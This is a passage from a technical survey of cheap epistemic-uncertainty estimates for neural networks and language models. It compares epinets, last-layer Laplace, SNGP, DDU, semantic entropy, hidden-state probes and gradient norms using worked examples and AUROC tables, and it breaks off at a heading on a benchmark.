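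A conventional network can only multiply its separate predictions, which always gives 0.25 here. An epinet uses the same index for all the labels and averages afterwards:

p(y₁, …, y_τ) = ∫ p(z) × p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z) dz

When the inputs differ, the joint prediction also reflects how much knowing one input's label would help predict another's. The joint log loss is the negative logarithm of the joint probability the model assigns to the labels that occurred. Osband and colleagues prove that a model with a low loss on single predictions can still be no better than random guessing for some decisions, while a low joint loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

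### An epinet against 100 networks

To test this on ImageNet, they trained 100 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 26 million parameters, and formed ensembles of up to 100 members. They also added epinets to trained ResNets of several sizes without changing the ResNets' weights. A model with an epinet and fewer parameters than two ResNet-50s had a lower joint loss than the full 100-member ensemble. The epinet hardly changed classification error or ordinary log loss. Using a larger ResNet improved both more efficiently than adding ensemble members did.

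The result is impressive but narrow. The researchers built each test batch by repeating two images, which gave informative joint scores without enormous batches. The score therefore depends on how well a model captures the effect one label should have on the prediction for an identical image. The comparison did not test whether an epinet detects unfamiliar images better than an ensemble of 100 networks. The ensemble members also had no fixed random parts of their own, which ensembles needed to do well with little data in the same paper's synthetic tests.

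### Choosing data for language models

Epinets have mainly been used with language models to decide which data to label. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, which has just over 100 million parameters, on the classification tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. At each step, they considered 40 unlabeled examples and obtained labels for the four whose predictions varied most across ten indices. On average, the model matched ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset with half as many labels.

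Choosing examples by the entropy of a single prediction did not always reach that level. An epinet with randomly chosen examples did much worse, so the benefit came from the choice of data, not the extra network. Ensembles and dropout also greatly reduced the number of labels needed, but took more compute. Ensembles did better here than in Gleave and Irving's work with reward models, perhaps because people agree more about GLUE labels than about which summary they prefer. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) uses the same design to choose training examples in languages with little labeled text.

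The same group at Google DeepMind then turned to learning from human preferences. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) attached ten small reward heads to the frozen features of Gemini Nano, a small language model. Training penalized each head for moving far from its own random starting weights, which kept the heads different. For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 answers. The program picked a head at random and took the answer that head scored highest, then repeated the random draw to get a different answer. It then asked which of the two was better.

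This took about 3,000 comparisons to reach the performance that choosing answers without regard to the reward model reached with 30,000. It also beat the best strategy the researchers found for a single reward head. The ten heads had about the same loss as one head on single predictions but a much lower joint loss, which fits the argument for joint predictions. Choosing the pair on which the heads disagreed most worked well early on and then fell behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this strategy kept gathering information about answers already known to be poor.

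*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and updated both the language model and the reward model as comparisons arrived. The reward model has a main head for the best estimate and 100 trainable heads, each paired with a fixed random network. The paper puts the added parameters at well under 5% of the total. The layer sizes it gives come to about 6% at Gemma's feature width of 3,584, which is still far fewer parameters than 100 separate reward models would need. The program generates 16 answers to each prompt and requests a comparison of the two whose predicted preference varies most across the heads.

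With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this approach matched a conventional method that collected 200,000 before training. The tenfold saving is not due to the heads alone, because continuous updating helped considerably even without uncertainty estimates. The paper's thousandfold figure is an extrapolation to a million comparisons. Both preference studies used a larger reward model in place of human raters. It was more complex than the model being trained, but real people may be inconsistent in ways that it is not.

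### A Gaussian over the final weights

Last-layer Laplace requires no new network. It is the same approximation as in Laplace-LoRA, applied to the output layer's weights instead of an adapter's. For a classifier with two classes, the steps are:

1. Finish training and keep the output weights, μ.
2. Run the training data through the network once and add up H = Σ p(1 − p) φφᵀ, where p is the predicted probability for each example and φ its features.
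3. Calculate the covariance of the weights, Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹, where λ is the strength of the prior.
4. For a new input, calculate the variance of the output score, v = φᵀΣφ.

The ordinary score is μᵀφ, which the network converts to a probability. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard approximation that reduces the score according to its variance:

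adjusted score = μᵀφ / √(1 + πv/8)

The sign stays the same, so the classifier makes the same decisions with less confidence.

For instance, suppose 1,100 training examples have features (1, 0) and 100 have features (0, 1). Both weights are 2.2, so the model gives every training example a probability of 90%. Each example adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the diagonal entry of H for its feature, for totals of 99 and 9. Adding λ = 1 gives 100 and 10, so the weights have variances of 1/100 and 1/10.

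| Features | Ordinary score | Variance | Ordinary probability | Adjusted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), common in training | 2.2 | 0.01 | 90% | 90% |
| (0, 1), rarer in training | 2.2 | 0.1 | 90% | 89.6% |
| (6, −5), unlike any training example | 2.2 | 2.86 | 90% | 82% |
| (0, 100), extremely far away | 220 | 1,000 | 100% | 99.998% |

The ordinary probability is 90% for three very different inputs, but the variance for the unusual combination is 286 times that for the common one. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) interprets this variance as a Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. The variance is also closely related to the coin flip network's estimate in the linear case, φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ, so last-layer Laplace in effect counts similar examples.

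Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, in a common type of network, the adjusted confidence stays below a fixed limit however far an input is from the data, while the ordinary confidence approaches 100%. But the limit can be so close to 100% that it makes no practical difference, as in the bottom row. The variance is a clearer warning than the adjusted probability.

This kind of uncertainty estimate is easy to add to a trained model. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) notes that fitting it takes one pass over the training data. *Laplace Redux* (2021), which comes with a software library, reports that Laplace methods are competitive with more popular alternatives and need much less computation. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the last-layer version to image generators, some with more than a billion parameters.

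A large vocabulary is the main obstacle, as with Laplace-LoRA. The output layer of the 70-billion-parameter example has about a billion weights, so their full covariance matrix would have about 10¹⁸ entries. A model of that size would need a much simpler approximation, such as treating all weights as independent. A reward model or a classifier with a few classes needs only 67 million entries per output.

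Variational last layers learn the Gaussian during training instead of fitting it afterwards. For a numerical prediction, if the weights have mean m and covariance S, the expected squared error is

(y − mᵀφ)² + φᵀSφ

Training minimizes this along with a penalty for moving away from the prior. The φᵀSφ term reduces the variance in directions that occur in the training data, and the penalty keeps the variance from shrinking in other directions. Because the formula already averages over all the weights, neither training nor prediction needs random samples. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) reports better accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs than its baselines. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of features. For one output of the 70-billion-parameter example, it would be about 0.1% of a forward pass.

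This simplicity limits the kinds of uncertainty the method can represent. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) points out that the output is always a Gaussian, which cannot be lopsided or have heavy tails, and that a classifier of this kind can express uncertainty only around linear boundaries in feature space. An epinet can represent more complicated variation because its head is nonlinear.

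### Measuring distance and density in feature space

In the two-feature example, an unfamiliar input with features near (0, 0) would have almost no variance, because v depends on the size of the features as well as their direction. SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, uses a measure of similarity that fades with distance:

similarity = exp(−‖φ − φ′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The constant ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. An input far from all the training examples resembles none of them, so the variance of its prediction returns to the high value it had before training. Comparing each input with every training example would be too slow, so SNGP passes the features through random cosine functions that approximate this similarity, then fits a Gaussian over the output weights, much as last-layer Laplace does.

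DDU, or deep deterministic uncertainty, leaves the output layer alone. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, run the training data through a finished classifier and calculate the mean m_y and covariance S_y of the features for each class y. The density at a new input's features is then

q(φ) = Σ_y q(y) × N(φ; m_y, S_y)

where q(y) is the class's share of the training data and N is the Gaussian density. Unlike the density models behind the original pseudo-counts, this one does not have to model raw images or text.

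Low density means high epistemic uncertainty, so the classifier's probabilities should not be trusted. When the density is high, the entropy of those probabilities estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues checked this by training on 1%, 2% and 10% of a dataset of handwritten digits, many of them deliberately ambiguous. With more training data, the density of test images rose, while the entropy of their predicted probabilities stayed roughly the same.

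Both SNGP and DDU need features that preserve distance. Different inputs should not get the same features, and a tiny change in the input should not move the features very far. A common method is spectral normalization in a network with residual connections. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input x, and spectral normalization limits how much g can stretch distances. If g multiplies distances by at most c < 1, two inputs a distance D apart remain between (1 − c)D and (1 + c)D apart after the block. The guarantee weakens with depth, and with c = 0.5, ten blocks could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

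Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU detected unfamiliar images better than SNGP and about as well as deep ensembles. Their tests included separating ImageNet photographs from unusual ones that tend to fool classifiers. DDU also matched an ensemble of three networks at choosing which images to label, even from a collection with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Gillis and Trappenberg also rate DDU and similar methods highly for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but conclude that separately trained full networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates overall. The epinet had a lower joint loss than SNGP on ImageNet, even after Osband's group tuned SNGP to reduce that loss.

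SNGP's developers tested it on BERT as well as on image classifiers, but both methods are harder to apply to a large generative model. The usual pretrained models do not use spectral normalization, and adding it would require retraining them. DDU also needs more than 8,192 examples of each class to estimate a covariance for 8,192 features. If every vocabulary token were a class, the covariances would take up almost 18 TB at two bytes per number. Sharing one covariance among all classes would solve the storage problem, but Mukhoti and colleagues found that separate covariances detected unfamiliar images better.

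### When unfamiliar inputs get familiar features

Like dropout in the last layer, a head that uses only the features cannot distinguish two inputs with identical features. If the backbone represents an unfamiliar disease as a common one, an epinet, a last-layer Gaussian and a density model will all treat it as the common one. Researchers call this feature collapse, and it can easily happen because training rewards a classifier for keeping what separates the known classes and discarding everything else.

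Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. In two older types of classifier, the clothing had about the same feature density as the digits. In a residual network with spectral normalization, the densities did not overlap. Softmax entropy did not separate clothing from digits in any of the three networks, so the improvement came from combining better features with a score that used them.

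Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) present the main evidence that this weakness matters less than people think in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* They approximated trained networks as linear functions of their weights and compared uncertainty about all the weights with uncertainty about only the last layer's. To draw a sample, their algorithm adds random noise to the chosen weights and trains the linear model until it fits the training data again. The samples' predictions then agree on the training data but can differ on other inputs.

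Neither version was consistently better at detecting errors or unfamiliar images. They also compared the two on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, after fine-tuning it to classify film reviews:

| Weights included | AUROC for errors | Time | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71 GB |
| Last layer only | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21 GB |

The difference in AUROC is within the variation between runs, but the last layer took a tenth of the time. Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

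That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Both versions describe small changes around a single trained network, so neither includes the very different features that another training run might learn. Deep ensembles do, and they performed best in the image tests small enough to run them. The GPT-2 test used only familiar reviews, where feature collapse is least likely to matter. In the theoretical analysis, which assumes untrained networks, the last layer does worse when training examples greatly outnumber features. A language model with 8,192 features and 15 trillion training tokens is an extreme case. The disadvantage disappeared after training in Wilson and colleagues' small experiments, but nobody knows whether it would at that scale. The results do support using the last layer instead of all the weights when the choice is between those two.

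A head can also be too certain even when the features are good. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to points in separate clusters. A network with the usual kind of fixed random part became almost certain in the gaps between clusters, and so did an ensemble of ten. The random part was nearly a straight line, so canceling it at the clusters also canceled it between them. When the researchers replaced it with random cosine functions like those in SNGP, which wiggle at a chosen scale, uncertainty grew with distance from the data. This works only if the distance between inputs reflects how similar they are.

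Other remedies give the head information that the final features may have lost. The fixed part of the ImageNet epinet included small random networks that took the image itself as input, which may have helped the epinet in the comparison with ensembles. Wilson and colleagues describe a proposal to compress the gradients of all the layers into a small set of additional features. In a language model, the head could also take features from several layers as input, which would add little computation because the forward pass already produces them.

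Even with these remedies, a head, like a LoRA ensemble, reveals little about what the backbone failed to learn in pretraining. Asghari and colleagues list modeling uncertainty deeper in the reward model, and in the language model itself, as future work. For now, a small head is most useful for a new task with its own labeled data, such as ranking answers or sorting documents. Detecting factual errors in generated text requires some other signal, such as the output of a probe trained on examples of the model's mistakes.

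## Scores from one unmodified model: sampled answers, hidden states and gradients

Several methods are designed to detect factual errors without changing the model's weights or adding ensemble members. They compute a score from the model's output probabilities, several sampled answers, its hidden states or its gradients. Researchers usually test these scores by how well they rank wrong answers above right ones. A score can do well on this test without measuring epistemic uncertainty.

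### Token entropy and the probability of an answer

A language model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so calculating the entropy of its next-token prediction adds little computation. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, it takes a few hundred thousand operations, compared with 140 billion for the forward pass of the 70-billion-parameter example.

Like FLUE, token entropy measures total uncertainty, so it can be equally high for the two Vänern prompts. To test how well entropy separates such cases, Ahdritz and colleagues took tokens on which a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, and tried to predict whether a 30-billion-parameter version would be almost certain or about as uncertain. The best threshold on the smaller model's entropy had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. They chose the narrow range to make the test hard.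 Over all tokens, the two models' entropies were strongly correlated, so entropy is useful for telling easy tokens from hard ones.

The simplest score for a whole answer is the negative logarithm of its probability. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is 0.684 and its score is 0.38 nats. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* for calculating this score on the answer the model gives when it picks the most probable token at every step. They reason that ten samples give a noisy estimate of the entropy over all possible answers, while this one answer usually comes close to the most probable one.

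Across six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three sets of questions, the score had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best method that used ten sampled answers. It did better in 10 of 12 comparisons when the models answered in short phrases, but in only three of six when they answered in full sentences. One likely reason is that full sentences can express the same fact in many ways. If a model divides its probability equally among five wordings of one answer, the score is 1.61 nats even though the model is certain of the fact.

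### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording by comparing meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model judges whether they do.
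3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. A simpler version uses each group's share of the ten answers, and works about as well.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

Suppose six of ten answers place Vänern in Sweden, three in Finland and one in Norway. With the simpler version, the semantic entropy is

−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.3 log 0.3 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

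It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and log 10, or 2.30 nats, if they all differed.

Grouping requires comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group, rather than every earlier answer, and stopping at the first match. The 6, 3 and 1 split takes 12 comparisons if the largest group appears first and the smallest last, and up to 22 in other orders. Ten answers take at least 9 comparisons, when they all agree, and at most 45, when they all differ. Each comparison can take two calls to the judging model, one for each direction of implication.

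Ten samples need less computation than ten ensemble members because the samples all use the same weights, so the model can process the prompt once and reuse its key-value cache for every sample. With a 1,000-token prompt and 50-token answers, generating ten samples in addition to the normal answer increases the number of tokens processed from 1,050 to 1,550 (48%). With 500-token answers, the number increases from 1,500 to 6,500.

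Long passages need more steps, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Their 21 biographies contained 150 claims, about seven each, so a typical biography needed at least 21 additional answers.

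In their main tests, which covered 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). In P(True), the model is given its own answer along with sampled alternatives and asked whether the answer is true, and the probability of "True" is the score. The models in these tests dated from 2023. Later comparisons have been less favorable to semantic entropy, which averaged 0.690 in Aichberger and colleagues' tests.

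Some failures come from the grouping. When one sampled answer gave only the year a television service launched and others gave the exact date, the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method and reports that the method needs 41% fewer generated answers, on average, for the same performance.

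### What samples from fixed weights can reveal

Aichberger and colleagues split the uncertainty of a model with weights θ* into two terms:

H(p(y | x, θ*)) + average over θ of KL(p(y | x, θ*) ‖ p(y | x, θ))

Here y is a whole answer, and the average is over other plausible weights θ drawn from the posterior. The entropy on the left is the aleatoric term, and the divergence on the right is the epistemic term. Sampling more answers from θ* improves the entropy estimate but gives no information about the divergence, which depends on what other weights would predict.

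Sampled answers can still reveal epistemic uncertainty when a question has only one right answer. A perfect model would always give that answer, so any variation in meaning comes from something the model has not learned. This variation counts as aleatoric in the formula because the given model's predictions are taken as the source of randomness. The inference fails for questions with several right answers, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

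Semantic entropy also misses consistent errors. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. A model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. If training had taught the model the wrong mutation, all ten answers could agree and the semantic entropy would be zero.

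### When sampling is worth the cost

*Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Xiong, Santilli and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that sample several answers, usually five to ten, with scores from a single answer across six datasets, six models and two ways of prompting. Sampling improved the AUROC by at most 0.02 in about 65% of these settings and had a clear advantage only on tasks that tested knowledge.

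The scores were only moderately correlated, which suggests that they pick up different signs of error. Xiong and colleagues therefore combined several features of a single answer, and the combination matched or beat the best existing methods.

Given these results, it is sensible to start with single-answer scores. Sampling is more likely to be worthwhile for factual questions with sentence-length answers, where wording affects the probability of the answer and the model may make up a different fact in each sample.

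### Checking against other models

Models from other developers can expose some of the errors that one model repeats consistently. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure how similar pairs of answers are in meaning and calculate three scores:

aleatoric = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

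total = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

epistemic = total − aleatoric

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its aleatoric score is zero. If that answer has an average similarity of 0.3 to the other models' answers, the total score is 0.7, all of it epistemic. If the other models give the same wrong answer, the total is zero and the error goes unnoticed.

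The main tests used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks. Hamidieh and colleagues kept the number of samples equal by comparing two answers from each model with ten answers from one. The total score had a higher average AUROC than the aleatoric score on every task. The gains were largest on questions that require combining several facts (0.15), conversational questions (0.14) and German-English translation (0.13).

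Among the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers were most consistent, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than right ones, as intended. But for choosing which questions to leave unanswered, the epistemic score alone was worse than the aleatoric score on seven of the ten tasks. The total score was better than either on all ten.

The method uses only the text a model generates, so it also works with models available only through an interface. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

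This method doesn't require training an extra model, but the other models still have to run. The five test models have about 39 billion parameters in total, which take up 78 GB at two bytes per parameter, and each model has to process the prompt. They differ in architecture and training, so they are more varied than copies of one model. But they learn from much of the same public text, so they can share popular misconceptions. A weaker model may also disagree because it lacks something the main model has learned, as with small draft models. Even so, adding one model less than half the size of the main one improved the ranking in Hamidieh and colleagues' tests.

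### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes a model's hidden state as input. A linear probe on 8,192 features takes only about 16,000 operations to run. Most of the effort goes into obtaining labeled examples for training, and the probe may fail on questions unlike those examples.

Ahdritz and colleagues used a large language model, rather than people, to label a smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric. They ran both models on the same text and kept the tokens on which the small one was uncertain. They labeled that uncertainty epistemic if the large model was almost certain of the next token, and aleatoric if the large model was about as uncertain as the small one. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the small model's hidden state alone. They balanced the two classes and matched the preceding tokens so that the probe could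 not succeed just by learning, for example, that many words can follow a period.

They trained the probes on Wikipedia articles and also tested them on other kinds of text. The table gives the AUROC of the linear probes.

| Small and large model | New Wikipedia articles | Computer code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
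| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The tests behind these scores were easier than the task a deployed system would face, because they left out tokens on which the large model was moderately certain. When Ahdritz and colleagues included those tokens, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from 85% to about 75%. Uncertainty about anything that neither model has learned is also labeled aleatoric. The similar probe that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained on little data did badly.

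Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels. Given the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in", they would put a possible completion, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", before it as if it were a separate document. They expected the model to copy this hint if it lacked the fact, but not if many continuations were reasonable. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for the 7B LLaMA model but only 0.61 for the 30B one. The method failed on Pythia, and it needs an extra pass for each hint.

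*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains linear probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. Sampling is needed only to label the training examples, and the labeling doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The paper reports that these probes work better on new kinds of questions than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct, and that hidden states contain information about semantic entropy even before the model starts to answer.

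The accuracy of probes trained on correctness often depends on the type of question. Farquhar and colleagues' version averaged an AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. It worked on other exam questions in related subjects, but not on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But for answering questions from a supplied text, *Uncertainty as feature gaps* reports improvements over other methods on both familiar and new datasets. Its method extracts a few features from hidden states using a small number of labeled examples.

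### Do hidden states add anything to the output?

A probe on a model's hidden states can succeed even if the output contains the same information. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

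Most of that information was already in the output probabilities. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, but the score for "yes" was always higher, so the model always answered "yes". Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008. When models wrote free-form answers, ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes on new kinds of question.

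Other recent tests also find small gains from hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds them to a strong set of output features. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether identifiers existed in a database, the gain was less than 0.005, partly because the output features were already close to perfect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the variation between test runs.

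A probe may succeed partly by recognizing hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states add little to predictions of correctness across different questions once each question's difficulty is known. They can still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty cannot do. It therefore makes sense to try combining the answer's probability, its length and an estimate of the question's difficulty before using a probe.

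### Deriving the gradient norm

Unlike most of these scores, the gradient norm is meant to estimate the variation that other plausible weights would produce. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, start with the probability p of an outcome under the trained weights θ*. For nearby weights, they approximate it with a straight line:

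p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

The gradient g lists how much p changes with each weight. If Σ is the covariance of the weights under the posterior, the variance of p is

Var(p) ≈ gᵀΣg

The formula has the same form as last-layer Laplace's, φᵀΣφ, but uses the gradient with respect to all the weights in place of the last layer's features.

For a large model, Σ is far too big to store. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that every weight has the same variance σ² and that the weights vary independently, so Σ = σ²I. The variance then becomes

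σ²gᵀg = σ²‖g‖²

σ² is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking, and the score is the squared length of the gradient. For an answer with several tokens, the average probability of its tokens replaces p. The estimate of the aleatoric part is p(1 − p), averaged over the tokens.

The assumption can change which input looks more uncertain. Suppose a model has two weights with variances of 0.01 and 0.04, and two inputs have the gradients below.

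| Gradient | Variance with the true covariance | Squared gradient norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.0013 | 0.1000 |
| (0.1, 0.25) | 0.0026 | 0.0725 |

The input in the bottom row is twice as uncertain under the true covariance, but it has the lower score because the gradient norm doesn't account for the greater uncertainty about the second weight.

### The evidence for equal variances

One argument for the assumption is that a better covariance is hard to estimate. Doing so requires the training data, which developers of large models rarely release, and using other data can introduce bias. Grünefeld and colleagues demonstrated this bias with a small language model trained to classify newsgroup posts. They estimated the covariance of its last layer from posts on all topics and used the resulting uncertainty scores as a reference. Scores that assumed equal variances had a rank correlation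 of 0.979 with the reference, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for scores that used a covariance estimated from a single topic. Each single-topic estimate gave relatively low uncertainty for its own topic. Scores based on a representative sample of posts did slightly better than those that assumed equal variances, at 0.984.

Their theoretical argument concerns the Laplace-LoRA covariance estimate, (F + λI)⁻¹. In large networks, the loss is almost flat in most directions, so most variances stay close to the prior value of 1/λ. But the loss curves steeply in the few directions that the training data determine well, and those may matter most for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A constant covariance does not account for how more data narrow the posterior, so only changes in the gradient can reflect what the model has learned.

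They also compared the score with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on problems small enough for nearly exact calculation. The rank correlations for classification ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. On one problem, the correlation was 0.97 for a model with 12 parameters, fell to 0.66 with about 17,000 and rose to 0.87 with a million. The correlation with a simpler reference method stayed above 0.95 for models with up to 67 million parameters. The approximation was weaker for numerical predictions. On a curved function, its rank correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for a Laplace approximation that estimated the covariance.

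The recovery at larger sizes is encouraging, but the language models in the later tests have billions of parameters, and there is no reference value for their epistemic uncertainty.

### The cost and results of the gradient norm

The score needs one forward and one backward pass through the finished text. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, this takes about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations on the 70-billion-parameter example, close to the 7 × 10¹⁴ needed to sample ten more 500-token answers. Computing the score is much faster than sampling because the two passes process all the tokens in parallel, whereas sampling produces them one by one. On TruthfulQA, scoring an answer took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds on an H100 processor, while P(True) and the entropy methods took 3 to 11 seconds. With a long prompt and short answers, the score would take more operations than sampling.

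The backward pass also needs memory for intermediate results. Storing a gradient for every weight at two bytes each would take another 140 GB, although a program can avoid this by summing the squared gradients one layer at a time. Systems built only to generate text may not support backward passes.

Grünefeld and colleagues tested the score on four language models, from OLMo 1B to Phi-4. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether an answer was correct.

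| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Aleatoric, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Gradient norm and p(1 − p) | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Combining the gradient norm with the aleatoric score gave the best result on TruthfulQA. The gradient norm alone only matched P(True) there and was close to guessing on TriviaQA. Most of the combination's performance comes from the aleatoric score, which needs no backward pass. Adding the gradient norm to it gave a statistically significant improvement on TruthfulQA but not on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy did far worse in these tests than in its original ones, so the table may understate what sampling can achieve.

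Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA creates a conflict between popular and true answers, whereas a model can memorize false trivia with complete confidence. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for detecting factual errors than people have assumed. Their estimate of it could equally be at fault. For a choice between two outcomes, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the model's logit, so the squared norm contains the factor p²(1 − p)². This factor is about 640 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. A confident error will therefore usually get a low uncertainty estimate, even if separately trained models would disagree about the answer.

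The results also varied widely between models. For Phi-4, the gradient norm had an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA but 0.42 on TriviaQA, which is worse than guessing. The unknown σ² differs between models, so their scores are not directly comparable. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the gradient norms of three models and tested it on the fourth, the average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. Dividing by the size of the weights did not solve this, so each new model would need its own labeled answers before anyone could set a threshold.

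## How to test a cheap estimate and choose one for a budget

An epistemic uncertainty score cannot be checked directly, because no dataset records what a model has failed to learn. A label shows only one outcome. If a model gives an answer a 70% probability and the answer is right, 70% may have been the correct probability, or the model may have lacked a fact that would have raised it to 100%. Researchers therefore test whether a score helps with a task that epistemic uncertainty should help with. A score can pass such a test for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty, so it matters what each test leaves out.

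### Five proxy tests

**Rejecting likely errors.** This test measures the model's accuracy when it abstains on the cases with the highest uncertainty scores. Aleatoric uncertainty also predicts errors, so a good result does not show that the score isolates epistemic uncertainty. The result also depends on how accurate the predictions are, which favors ensembles even when their scores rank cases no better.

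**Detecting out-of-distribution inputs.** A score that measures only novelty can do well on this test and still be useless for predicting mistakes on familiar inputs. Results also depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data.

**Choosing data to label.** An ensemble can do better on this test because it picks better examples or because it predicts better from the same examples. Separating the two effects requires also training the same ensemble on randomly chosen examples.

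**Matching a reference ensemble.** One test is whether the low-compute score ranks inputs in the same order as a real ensemble, usually of smaller models. Public model families with several training seeds, such as Pythia, can supply the ensemble without further training. But the ensemble misses any error that all its members share, which in language models is most of the error. The two scores may also agree only because hard inputs tend to raise every uncertainty score. To control for this, one can group inputs into narrow bands of total entropy and calculate the correlation between the scores within each band.

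Datasets with many labels for each input allow the closest thing to a direct check of an uncertainty estimate. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small images. If the votes give the true distribution p\*, then KL(p\* ‖ p) is the error of the prediction p, excluding the randomness in the labels. But the votes are only a sample. With 15 votes on an image whose labels tend to split evenly between two classes, each class's share has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

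### The probly benchmark

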